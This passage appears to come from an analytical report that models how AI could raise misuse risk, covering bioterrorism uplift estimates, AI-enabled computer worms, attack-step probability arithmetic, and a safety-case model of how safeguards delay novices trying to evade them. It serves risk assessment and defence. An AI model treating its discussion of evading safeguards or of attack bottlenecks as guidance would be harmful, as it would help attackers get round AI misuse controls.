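Righetti's summary tables mislabel the third row as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped". In the detailed section, the same parameter is the operational success rate, and 22,000 of the 33,000 biologists who succeed in the laboratory also succeed in the real world, which fits a rate of about 65%. The detailed section also gives 26% for the other two groups, while the opening summary gives 33%.

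With the values in the table above, 20,100 biologists could carry out an attack today (150,000 × 20% × 67%). If 0.3 per million of them try each year, there would be about 0.006 attempts a year, or six per thousand years. The next table shows the same calculation for each group, with rounded results.

| Attempts per thousand years by capable people | Today | AI scenario | AI scenario with today's willingness |
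|---|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates | 6.0 | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Science graduates | 2.0 | 43.6 | 21.8 |
| Others | 0.7 | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| Total | 8.7 | 68.8 | 40.4 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic (20% of attempts) | 0.17% | 1.4% | 0.8% |

Today, biologists with doctorates account for about 70% of the attempts, even though they are a small minority of capable people. In the AI scenario, science graduates account for 63%.

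The last column shows how much the estimate depends on people's willingness to attack. Righetti doubles willingness for the two less trained groups because more people might try if they knew that AI greatly improved their chances. This is plausible, but the trial would not measure willingness. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises to 1.4% with the doubling and 0.8% without it. If the detailed section's 26% is used, it rises to 1.1% with the doubling and 0.7% without it.

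If AI changed only the share of science graduates who can make the virus, which is what the trial would measure, the yearly chance would rise from 0.17% to 0.57%. That is a third of the increase in the full scenario. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions about the other groups and about willingness.

Greater willingness has little effect while few people are capable. Doubling willingness alone would raise the yearly chance only from 0.17% to 0.23%. Righetti finds the same pattern when he varies the parameters for science graduates alone. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year when he sets only laboratory success to 10%, and below 33,000 when he sets only willingness to one per million, but they exceed 100,000 when he sets both.

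### The published figures and the reviewers' estimates

Righetti's results come from Monte Carlo simulations, so they differ somewhat from what you get by multiplying his central values. The brackets show his 90% ranges.

| Result | Today | AI scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
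| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

The number of people able to attack rises elevenfold, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly able people come from groups that Righetti considers less willing to attack.

The ranges overlap heavily, but most of the uncertainty is about parameters that affect both columns, so the overlap does not mean that AI might have no effect. For instance, if people are ten times as willing as Righetti thinks, the risk is ten times as high both today and in the AI scenario. The ratio between the columns is less uncertain than either column, although it still depends on his assumptions about what AI changes.

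The published figure for expected deaths, 2,000 a year, is the median of the simulations, the value that half of them exceed. Multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million gives 3,750 deaths a year, almost twice as many. An expected value is usually the mean, which is higher here because a few simulations produce enormous numbers of deaths. A government that wants to compare this danger with others by average yearly deaths would need the mean.

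Righetti asked six specialists and five superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) to review a draft and make their own estimates. Their median estimate of the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.1% today (range 0.01% to 1%) to 0.6% in the AI scenario (0.1% to 3.3%). Their median estimate of yearly deaths rose from 2,000 (100 to 68,000) to 8,000 (550 to 250,000). GovAI's web page for *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* presents the 0.1% and 0.6% figures as Righetti's own conclusion, so quotations of the study can differ.

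The specialists expected AI to make far fewer people able to attack than Righetti did. Their median estimate rose from 75,000 to 350,000 people, while his rose from 89,000 to 981,000. Their median for the chance of an epidemic tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. The specialists' medians may not reflect any one person's view, because the middle answer to each question can come from a different specialist.

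The reviewers' broad agreement with Righetti only modestly supports his estimates. They had read his reasoning and numbers before they gave their own, and he acknowledges that this may have anchored them. Some reviewers' ranges for the same parameter did not overlap.

### GovAI's model of computer worms

A computer worm is a malicious program that spreads from one machine to another by itself. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate the damage from worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on large numbers of machines. They argue that the main bottleneck in such attacks is obtaining an elite exploit, their term for code that can remotely take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything.

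Attackers are sorted by the resources and skills available to them rather than by education. The numbers come from a small survey and are rough.

| Attackers | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Well-known criminal groups and similar organisations | 100 to 1,000 |
| States with strong cyber forces, such as Iran and North Korea | 10 to 50 |
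| The most capable states, such as the United States, China and Russia | About 5 |

Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if AI enabled 25% of moderately skilled hackers working alone to develop elite exploits within three months of full-time work. If these hackers correspond to the individual professionals in the table, 2,500 to 25,000 more people would have the crucial skill. Even the lower figure is more than twice the number of criminal groups and states in the three rows below them.

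In the comparison world, AI stops improving, so the estimates cover only what the new ability adds to existing AI. The scenario also assumes an open-weight model without safeguards.

Their risk model, which combines ability, willingness and damage for each type of attacker, implies that the expected damage from the first major worm attack would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. When they asked respondents directly about the total risk, the median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, and the researchers advise treating the results as order-of-magnitude estimates.

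A leak in 2017 provides some evidence that elite exploits are the bottleneck. In April of that year, a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. But Russia was responsible for NotPetya, so the episode is weaker evidence of what hobbyists would do with such an exploit.

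For hobbyists, the researchers look further back, to the period from 1998 to 2005, when security was weaker and individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of machines. This history suggests that many unskilled people would release worms again if AI made it easy enough, but it is weaker evidence that they would destroy data. The Melissa worm of 1999, for example, did its damage by overloading networks and left the data on infected machines alone. Some people who would release a disruptive worm might hesitate to release one that wipes hospital records.

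Respondents agreed on the order of magnitude of the total risk but disagreed substantially about how willing states are to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Two people can therefore reach similar totals while expecting different attackers, and might then recommend different precautions.

The survey ended in January 2026, before Anthropic developed Claude Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits than earlier ones. When they wrote, Halstead and Righetti did not think their threshold had been met, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong cyber safeguards. But they could not rule out that an open-weight model of that quality would meet it. The median expert had expected this ability to arrive in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. The researchers now consider these forecasts conservative.

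### Lone attackers and states

In both GovAI models, much of the new ability goes to people with modest skills. An older model helps explain when such people become more dangerous than powerful organisations. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many weak actors or the few powerful ones pose the greater biological risk. In their model, an attack is a chain of steps, and the number of actors falls steeply as their power rises. An actor's chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, staying low for weak actors, rising quickly with greater power, and levelling off for the most powerful.

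*Who Should We Fear More* concludes that if a biological attack happened, a powerful actor would probably be responsible, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps needed for an attack falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose 10,000 weak actors each have a 10% chance of succeeding at each step, 10 powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and everyone makes one attempt.

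| Steps in the attack | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |

Each extra step cuts the weak actors' successes by 90% but the powerful actors' by only 10%. If an AI system could reliably do three of the six steps for anyone, the powerful actors' successes would rise by 37%, but the weak actors' would rise a thousandfold and become more numerous. In practice, AI may help with the easier steps but leave a hard one in place, where most weak actors would still fail.

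Chan and colleagues expect that AI may improve states' abilities by a smaller percentage than those of less powerful attackers, because states' abilities are already high. But they expect that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, private data and advanced laboratories. Suppose that AI multiplies the expected harm from lone attackers by ten, from $1 million to $10 million a year, and raises the expected harm from states by 10%, from $1 billion to $1.1 billion. States then account for $100 million of the added harm and lone attackers for $9 million.

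This comparison also depends on willingness. A state that could already carry out an attack but has chosen not to may make the same choice with better tools, and its extra ability would then add nothing to expected harm.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish organised groups, which can pool skills and equipment to put information from AI into practice, from insiders, who can get around checks that would stop an outsider. They recommend that testers report uplift separately for different kinds of user and levels of expertise. An average over all users would be hard to use in models like these, because raising the share of capable people by 10 percentage points adds 15,000 people in Righetti's smallest group and 20 million in his largest.

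## Higher chances of success at each step

AI can increase harm by helping existing attackers succeed more often. If the 1,000 extortionists still make 2,000 attempts a year but more of those attempts succeed, their victims lose more money. Analysts represent this effect by raising the probability of success at one or more steps.

The rule for combining steps comes from counting the attempts that remain. In the extortion example, dividing the number of attempts that pass each step by the number that reach it gives:

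1,000/2,000 × 400/1,000 × 200/400 × 100/200 = 100/2,000 = 5%

The numbers in the middle cancel, leaving only the last and the first. In general, this is the chain rule of probability:

end-to-end success = P(step 1) × P(step 2 given step 1) × P(step 3 given steps 1 and 2) × …

Murray and colleagues use this rule in their cyber models and note that the factors don't have to follow the order of the attacker's steps.

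Analysts calculate the uplift in end-to-end success by dividing each step's probability of success with AI by its probability without AI, then multiplying the ratios. A step that succeeds with probability *p* without AI can multiply the uplift by at most 1/*p*.

| Change in the extortion example | End-to-end success | Total uplift | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | × 1 | $100 million |
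| First step always succeeds (0.5 → 1) | 10% | × 2 | $200 million |
| Second step always succeeds (0.4 → 1) | 12.5% | × 2.5 | $250 million |
| All four steps rise by 20% | 10.4% | × 2.07 | $207 million |
| All four steps always succeed | 100% | × 20 | $2 billion |

Raising the chance of success at each of the four steps by a fifth does slightly more harm than making the first step certain to succeed, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.07. Small improvements are also much harder to detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs almost 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, but only a little over 20 per group for a rise from 40% to 80%. A series of small trials could therefore find no significant uplift at any step even though AI had doubled the overall chance of success.

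An improvement of 10 percentage points also has a larger relative effect at steps where the success rate is low. It doubles a rate of 10% but raises a rate of 80% by only an eighth.

### Required steps and alternative methods

Murray and colleagues take their steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacker behaviour. It lists 14 tactics, which are goals an attacker may need to achieve, and a larger number of techniques for achieving them. The researchers include a tactic in a model only if failing at it would defeat the whole attack, so an attempt must succeed at every tactic in the model.

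Murray and colleagues combine the techniques within a tactic using AND, OR or CHOICE gates. With a CHOICE gate, any one technique is enough, but the attacker can try only one, for example because a second try would risk exposure. If a share *w* of attackers choose a technique that works with probability *a*, and the rest choose one that works with probability *b*, the step succeeds with probability *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*.

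Suppose methods A and B each work 40% of the time, and an AI system raises B to 80%.

| How the methods combine | Without AI | With AI | Uplift for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers need both | 16% | 32% | × 2 |
| Either is enough, and attackers try both | 64% | 88% | × 1.4 |
| Attackers pick one, and half pick each | 40% | 60% | × 1.5 |
| Attackers pick one, and all switch to B | 40% | 80% | × 2 |

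A test of method B would give the same result in all four cases. To estimate the uplift for the step from that result, the analyst also needs to know how attackers combine the methods and, if they must pick one, whether they will notice that B is now the better choice.

Some steps almost never fail outright but can be done well or badly. Murray and colleagues sometimes give an attacker's preparations a 100% success rate, because the attempt wouldn't start without them. The model counts a failure to prepare as a reduction in attempts per year. If AI helps attackers prepare better, analysts have to represent that as a higher success rate at a later step. An analyst who linked a test of preparation skills only to the preparation step would find no uplift, since that step is already at 100%.

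The models also treat every step as either a success or a failure. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers can partly succeed, for instance by completing a step but leaving traces that make a later one harder. An AI system that only helped attackers leave fewer traces might not change the success rate of the step where they used it.

### When success at one step predicts success at the next

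Many analysts simplify the chain rule by assuming that steps are independent, meaning that success at one step doesn't change the chances of success at another. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) calls this assumption standard. An attack tree is a diagram that divides an attack into required and alternative steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (2015) describes several extensions of attack trees that account for the order of steps or the influence of one step on another, including some that use conditional probabilities.

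The assumption that steps succeed independently is hard to defend when attackers differ in skill. Suppose half of all attackers have a 90% chance of success at each of four steps, the other half have a 10% chance, and each group makes 5,000 attempts.

| Stage | Skilled attempts left | Unskilled attempts left | Total left | Success rate at this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | |
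| After step 1 | 4,500 | 500 | 5,000 | 50% |
| After step 2 | 4,050 | 50 | 4,100 | 82% |
| After step 3 | 3,645 | 5 | 3,650 | 89% |
| After step 4 | 3,280 | 1 | 3,281 | 90% |

If everyone tried every step, the average success rate at each step would be 50%. An analyst who assumed the steps were independent would multiply four of these averages and get 6%. The true chance of completing all four steps is 33%, because almost everyone who passes the first step is skilled.

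The same mistake makes AI look more helpful than it is. Suppose an AI system raises the unskilled half's success rate to 90% at every step. End-to-end success then doubles, from 33% to 66%. An analyst who assumed independence would report a more than tenfold rise, from 6% to 66%, overstating the uplift by a factor of five because their baseline was too low by that factor.

Using the correct rates from the table doesn't fully solve the problem, because AI can change who reaches each step. Suppose the system helps the unskilled half only with the first step, raising their success rate there to 90%. The overall rate at that step rises from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8. If the analyst left the other three rates alone, estimated end-to-end success would rise by the same factor, from 33% to 59%. But the unskilled attackers still fail at the later steps, so the true figure stays at 33%. The success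 rate at the second step falls from 82% to 50% because more unskilled attackers now reach it, although nobody has become worse at it. An analyst who raises the success rate at one step therefore has to re-estimate the later rates for the new mix of attackers.

Murray and colleagues describe two ways to represent such dependence. Modelers could include the attacker's skill as a cause that affects several steps. If they can't identify the cause, they could use a copula, a mathematical function that sets how strongly outcomes are correlated without changing the probability of each one. Murray and colleagues left both out of their cyber models to keep them simple, but they model amateurs, criminal groups and states separately, which should make differences in skill within each model smaller than in the example.

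Their experts estimate each step on the condition that the previous one succeeded. This works if the experts assume that all the earlier steps succeeded too. If they consider only the step immediately before, they miss some of the evidence of the attacker's skill from earlier successes. In the example, they would then estimate 82% for each of the last three steps, and end-to-end success would be 28% instead of 33%.

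An attacker may also need to repeat the same kind of step. If a step with a 70% chance of success must be done three times, the chance of passing all three is 34% when the outcomes are independent, but 70% when a method that works once keeps working against the same target. Murray and colleagues ask experts for one probability that covers all the repetitions, and admit that this is hard to estimate.

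The chance that at least one of several alternative methods works also depends on whether they fail on the same targets. Two methods that each work 40% of the time have a 64% chance of at least one success if they are independent. That chance falls to 40% if the same well-defended targets resist both, and rises to 80% if each method works only on targets where the other fails.

### Bottlenecks

Suppose another attack has three easy steps, each with a 90% chance of success, and one hard step with a 7% chance. About 5% of attempts succeed, as in the extortion example. An AI system that made all three easy steps certain to succeed would raise that rate only to 7%, while one that made the hard step certain to succeed would raise it to 73%. The hard step is a bottleneck, meaning that its difficulty largely determines whether the attack succeeds. The extortion attack has no such bottleneck, because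 making even its hardest step certain to succeed would multiply the harm by only 2.5.

Some researchers define bottlenecks by their share of an attack's total cost. Murray and colleagues think researchers can also use probability to identify bottlenecks, and that this approach may suit more kinds of risk.

A low probability alone doesn't show that one missing ability is holding attackers back. The analyst could split the 7% step into four required steps of about 51% each. End-to-end success would be the same, but no step would look especially hard. A more useful test is whether a single new ability would get attackers through all four steps. If so, the steps still form one bottleneck.

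Halstead and Righetti identified writing elite exploits as a bottleneck for computer worms. Murray and colleagues found weaker evidence for bottlenecks in other cyberattacks. They had nine human experts estimate the uplift for one of their nine risk models and used language models to simulate experts for the rest. In explaining their estimates, the simulated experts often mentioned narrow bottlenecks that, once passed, would make attackers much more capable. For attacks on large infrastructure sites, they consistently identified sophisticated exploits as AI's current limit. The same language model played all five simulated experts, so their agreement doesn't count as five separate opinions.

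GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* finds no single narrow technical bottleneck of this kind. It considers an attack that causes $100 billion of economic damage, which would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption of any grid cyberattack on record. The study examines two routes, physically damaging critical equipment and causing a spreading blackout that the attackers then sustain. In both, the main constraint appears to be the capacity to coordinate many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

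The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a broadly similar account. It says a major grid attack would take months of planning, significant resources and a team with broad expertise, and it considers states the main threat.

Suppose an attack must succeed against all of 50 targets, with an independent 90% chance at each. It would work only 0.5% of the time. Raising the chance at each target to 99% would raise end-to-end success to 61%, an increase of more than a hundredfold. But if the attackers can try 60 targets and need any 50, a 90% chance at each already gives them a 97% chance overall. The analyst therefore needs to know how many targets the attackers can fail against and still succeed overall. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because the first few attacks could alert the defenders of the other targets.

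This arithmetic still depends on the attackers having enough people and time to attack every target. A benchmark that tests an AI system on one target at a time provides little evidence about whether the system could help a small group manage fifty operations at once. For the $100 billion attack, help with managing many operations may matter more than another improvement in technical skill.

GovAI concludes that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly precautions aimed specifically at it. AI that enabled less skilled attackers to carry out such an attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation or escalation seems to make them reluctant to do so outside active conflict. GovAI considers attacks causing $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier and thinks they may provide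 more useful thresholds.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed early claims that the information chatbots provide would help people carry out biological attacks. One exercise with students suggested that it would, but did not compare chatbots with the internet. OpenAI made that comparison in a trial of 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 undergraduates and, like RAND, found no statistically significant uplift.

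Peppin and colleagues argued that even a real improvement in access to information might leave the likelihood of an attack low. Getting information is usually only an early step, and an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skills. They knew of no experiment that linked better information to success at later steps, and recommended studying the whole chain of steps. They also said it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility that AI could increase the risk, and that their findings did not settle what future models could do.

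The chain rule supports part of this argument. Suppose AI raises the success rate of the information step from 50% to 100%, and only one in 1,000 attempts that pass this step gets through the later ones. The chance that the whole attack succeeds then doubles from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, even though the later steps are as hard as before. Doubling a small probability can matter a great deal for an attack that could kill millions of people.

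But the calculation assumes that people who needed AI to pass the information step are as likely to pass the later steps as those who didn't. If they are like the unskilled attackers in the earlier example, the total will hardly change. The increase in risk from better information therefore depends on the practical skills of the people who gain it.

Researchers have since done some of the work that Peppin and colleagues called for. Righetti's 2025 model covers the chain from laboratory work to an epidemic, although many of its numbers are judgements. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study that tested novices on laboratory tasks instead of grading written plans. The study found no significant improvement in completion with mid-2025 models, which supports the view that later steps still stopped most novices at that time. The evidence in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* is older and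 comes from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

### How finely to divide an attack

Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes the steps easier to match to benchmarks. It can also show which part of the attack AI affects and where better defences would help most. Murray and colleagues generally keep splitting steps until the model represents the different ways AI could help attackers.

Modelers also have reasons to limit the number of steps. They leave out steps that help an attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that would fail for the same reason as an earlier one, since including them would count that failure twice. They don't split a step that already succeeds very often, because the details would hardly change the result. They also don't split a step when they have data on how often it succeeds but not on how attackers do it. For state attackers, whose methods are often unknown,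 they prefer broad steps to speculative detail.

The main danger of splitting a step into smaller ones is that they may describe only one way of completing it. Suppose attackers complete a step 41% of the time, according to records. An analyst splits it into three smaller steps, all required and each with a 70% chance of success, and gets 34% overall. This estimate is too low because the analyst left out another method that works 10% of the time. If the two methods succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.66 × 0.90 = 41%.

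This omission can make the estimated uplift too high or too low. If AI makes one of the three smaller steps certain to succeed, the fine model's estimated chance of success rises by 43%, from 34% to 49%. The true chance rises by only 32%, from 41% to 54%, because some attackers would have succeeded with the other method anyway. If AI instead raises the omitted method's chance of success from 10% to 50%, the true chance rises from 41% to 67%, while the fine model's estimate doesn't change.

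A common way to allow for this is to add a leak term, which is an extra probability of success by methods outside the model. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they probably haven't included every method, but set the leak to zero for simplicity. Adding a 10% leak would correct the baseline in the example. To get the uplift right, the analyst would also have to estimate how AI changes the leak, and it's hard to choose a benchmark for methods that nobody has listed.

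The work required of experts also limits how detailed a model can be. Murray and colleagues' model of ransomware attacks on small companies has ten parameters. With five levels of AI capability for each, every expert has to make 50 estimates, each with a range and an explanation. Murray and colleagues considered building a detailed attack tree for a typical computer network, but decided against it because one network couldn't represent the variety of real ones, data on specific networks is scarce, and experts might have had to estimate more parameters than they could manage.

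Broad steps shift the difficulty to the experts who estimate them. An expert can allow for methods that the analyst never listed, but has to weigh every possible method at once, including any repetitions. Broad steps are also harder to match to a benchmark, although some tests cover a whole sequence, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack.

An analyst can use both levels if records exist for the broad step. Experts estimate the chance of success at each fine step, and the analyst checks whether the product of those estimates agrees with the recorded rate. In the example, the gap between 34% and 41% would be a reason to look for a missing method before adding AI to the model. A match would be weaker evidence, because the errors from an omitted method and an overestimated step can cancel out.

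## Shorter preparation and more frequent attempts

AI can also increase harm by saving attackers time, even if every step is as likely to succeed as before. An attacker who finishes sooner can start again sooner, which raises the number of attempts per year. Some people who would have given up on a long project may complete a short one. The police or the victim's security staff also have less time to notice an attempt, so they stop fewer of them.

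In the extortion example, doubling each actor's attempts from two to four a year doubled the harm. AI could have this effect by cutting the work for each attempt from six months to three, if the actors kept working all year. But a criminal who earns enough from two attempts might stop there, and someone planning a single catastrophic attack has no use for a second. In SaferAI's cyber models, the number of attempts per actor is never the largest driver of the added risk. For rare attacks that take months to prepare, persistence and detection probably matter more than the number of attempts.

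### A model of success and time invested

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a company could estimate the risk from an AI assistant that has safeguards against harmful use. The model covers novices, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it.

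The model uses two curves. The success curve, *p*(*t*), gives the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time *t*. The other curve, *f*(*t*), is the probability density of the time that novices invest, which describes how many stop after a month, how many after a year, and so on. The yearly risk is:

risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from 0 to infinity

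Here *a* is the expected number of attempts a year and *D* is the expected damage per success. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who makes an attempt, so the full expression is the usual product of attempts, end-to-end success probability and harm per success.

AI changes the success curve because people get further in the same time. Clymer and colleagues use *p*<sub>none</sub> for the curve without the assistant, *p*<sub>pre</sub> for the assistant before the company adds safeguards, and *p*<sub>post</sub> for the assistant with safeguards. The uplift is the difference between two risks:

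uplift = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>post</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* − *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

In the paper, the second integral contains *p*<sub>pre</sub> instead of *p*<sub>none</sub>. This must be a misprint, since the paper defines the risk that this integral calculates as the risk with no assistant available.

Safeguards enter the model as added time. Without them, a novice makes *Q* harmful requests per unit of time, so *r* requests take *r*/*Q*. Safeguards add *E*(*r*), the total time a novice loses in getting *r* requests answered despite them, including time lost to account bans. The company estimates this by paying testers to try, and recording how long they need. Novices who have received the same answers have made the same progress, so for every *r*:

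*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

For example, if three months of work would give a 10% chance of success without safeguards, and the safeguards add two months, reaching that chance takes five months.

Clymer and colleagues make six assumptions:

- Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least the two weeks that count as an attempt.
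- A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread uniformly over time.
- Each attempt is independent.
- The assistant affects risk only through the time that an attempt requires.
- Novices make the same requests as they would without safeguards, in the same order, but spend more time evading the safeguards.
- Novices aim to get a fixed number of requests answered each day and would not benefit meaningfully from more.

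The researchers acknowledge that some of these assumptions are false but say that analysts can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. For instance, fixing the number of attempts leaves out attackers who start again sooner and people who try only because the project has become shorter. An analyst could allow for both by choosing a high value for *a*.

The fifth assumption can also make the uplift negative. In the equations, novices keep using the assistant even if safeguards take up more of their time than it saves, so they do worse than people who never had it. Real attackers could stop using it, so an analyst shouldn't let *p*<sub>post</sub> fall below *p*<sub>none</sub>.

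### How long would-be attackers persist

The model depends on an estimate of how much time people will invest. Righetti gives one for lone bioterrorists, starting from those who invest at least a month.

| Time invested | Share who persist that long | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 100% | |
| 3 months | 32% | 20% to 60% |
| 6 months | 16% | 7% to 40% |
| 12 months | 8% | 2% to 30% |
| 24 months | 4% | 1% to 20% |

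Roughly half the people drop out each time a project's duration doubles. If a project takes 12 months, 8 in 100 finish it. If AI cuts it to 3 months, 32 in 100 finish, four times as many, with no change in their determination. Righetti's range for the share who remain after each doubling is 35% to 70%, so the increase could be anywhere from about twofold to eightfold.

These shares can be put into the model from Clymer and colleagues. Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, everyone who finishes succeeds, and each success causes $1 million of damage.

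| Situation | Length of project | People who finish | Yearly harm | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 8 | $8 million | |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 32 | $32 million | $24 million |
| Safeguards add 3 months | 6 months | 16 | $16 million | $8 million |
| Safeguards add 9 months | 12 months | 8 | $8 million | None |

The uplift depends on how the delay varies between people, as well as on its average. Suppose the safeguards delay half the people by nine months and the other half not at all. Then 20 people finish, half of 32 plus half of 8. An analyst who assumed the average delay of 4.5 months for everyone would expect only about 13. Clymer and colleagues avoid this error by treating *E*(*r*) as a random variable.

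Righetti's estimates of persistence are based on limited evidence. He used a set of 13 plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, of which at least three (23%) lasted a year, and a set of 14 plots by lone attackers, mostly with explosives, of which at least one (7%) did. Police arrested many of the plotters, who might otherwise have persisted for longer. But people who gave up after a few weeks may never have appeared in any record. Righetti also surveyed specialists and forecasters, and checked his figures against studies of diets, online courses and New Year's resolutions.

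In reality, most people who invest the time would still fail. The median respondent in the survey thought a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making the virus in a laboratory after 3 months, 3.5% after 6 months and 7% after 12. The next table combines these figures with Righetti's persistence estimates for 10,000 science graduates who invest at least a month. It also shows the results if AI doubled their speed, so that 3 months of work achieved what used to take 6.

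| Time they will invest | People | Successes today | Successes at double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 months | 3,200 | 0 | 26 |
| 3 to 6 months | 1,600 | 13 | 56 |
| 6 to 12 months | 800 | 28 | 56 |
| 12 months or more | 800 | 56 | 56 |
| Total | | 97 | 194 |

The calculation is rough because it gives everyone in a row the success rate for the shortest time in that row, and it counts no successes below the equivalent of 3 months' work today. The last row doesn't change because the estimates stop at 12 months. Still, the number of successes doubles, and all the extra ones come from people who would invest less than a year. Today, people who invest a year or more account for over half of the successes. Righetti concludes that AI would have to speed up novices substantially within a window of 3 to 6 months to make a large difference, because so few of them would keep going for longer.

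Faster work also gives people more chances to correct their mistakes. In an example from Righetti, ten people want to build a weapon. Eight will work for one month, which is enough for one try each, with a 10% chance of success. The other two will work for three months and make three tries each, with a 50% chance overall. (Three independent tries would give only 27%, so the example implies that people learn from failure.) The expected number of successes is 8 × 10% + 2 × 50% = 1.8. If AI lets everyone make three tries within a month, it rises to 10 × 50% = 5. This figure excludes any further tries the two persistent people could make in their remaining two months.

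### Work that AI does not speed up

Suppose an attack takes eight weeks and AI does six weeks of that work ten times as fast. Those six weeks shrink to 0.6, but the other two remain, so the attack takes 2.6 weeks, which is only 3.1 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the attack would be only four times faster. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

The effect on attempts per year depends on whether attackers have to work during the other two weeks themselves. If they do, they can make at most 3.1 times as many attempts. If they are only waiting for a delivery or for a victim to reply, they can work on other attempts. Each attempt then needs 0.6 weeks of their work instead of six, so they could make up to ten times as many, although each one still takes 2.6 weeks from start to finish.

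Persistence and detection may also depend on different kinds of time. Attackers may give up from exhaustion, which depends on hours worked, or because they lose interest or run out of rent money, which depends on how much calendar time has passed. A test of how quickly an AI system completes a task doesn't measure the time spent waiting or the work that people still have to do.

### Less time in which to be detected

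Analysts can assume that attackers are detected at a constant rate. At a rate of 10% a month, the chance of staying undetected for *t* months is e<sup>−0.1*t*</sup>, which is 30% over 12 months and 74% over 3. (If the police caught exactly 10% of the remaining attackers each month, the figures would be 28% and 73%.) Cutting a project from 12 months to 3 therefore makes it about 2.5 times as likely to escape detection.

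If we combine this with Righetti's persistence estimates, 8% × 30% = 2.4% of people would finish a 12-month project undetected and 32% × 74% = 24% would finish a 3-month one, a tenfold increase. But his case studies include plots that ended in arrest, so the persistence estimates may already account for some detection. An analyst should remove the arrests from the persistence data before multiplying the two.

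Real detection rates may also be much lower than 10% a month. Righetti cites 2015 work by Smith and colleagues, who found that lone terrorists lasted an average of 1,900 days between their first preparatory act and their arrest. About 80% lasted more than a year. If the arrest rate were constant, 95% would last three months, so shortening a 12-month project to three months would raise their chance of avoiding arrest until they finished by a factor of only 1.2. Terrorist groups lasted 370 days on average and only half lasted more than a year, which gives a factor of 1.7. These figures cover people whom the police eventually arrested, and Righetti notes that it is unclear how much illegal activity they did during that time.

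In cyberattacks, the relevant period is often much shorter. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that in investigations by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, the median time between a break-in and its discovery was 14 days in 2025, up from 11 the year before. If an undetected intruder faces the same chance of discovery each day, one who needs 14 days has a 50% chance of finishing unnoticed, and one who needs two days has a 91% chance. For espionage the median was 122 days, so cutting the time needed from 14 days to two raises the chance only from 92% to 99%. Spies also often want to stay in a network as long as possible, so they may have little interest in finishing sooner.

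A constant rate also assumes that risk comes from the passage of time. If attackers mostly give themselves away through particular actions, such as a suspicious purchase, doing the same things in three months instead of twelve wouldn't make them safer. It might make them easier to spot, because the suspicious actions would come closer together.

Faster attacks also leave AI companies less time to react. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if an assistant's safeguards suddenly stopped working. In their example, the estimated risk took three months to exceed the company's limit, because novices needed time to complete their attempts. A company that could fix the safeguards or restrict access within one month would act soon enough. But one month would be too slow if the assistant enabled someone to cause large-scale harm within days.

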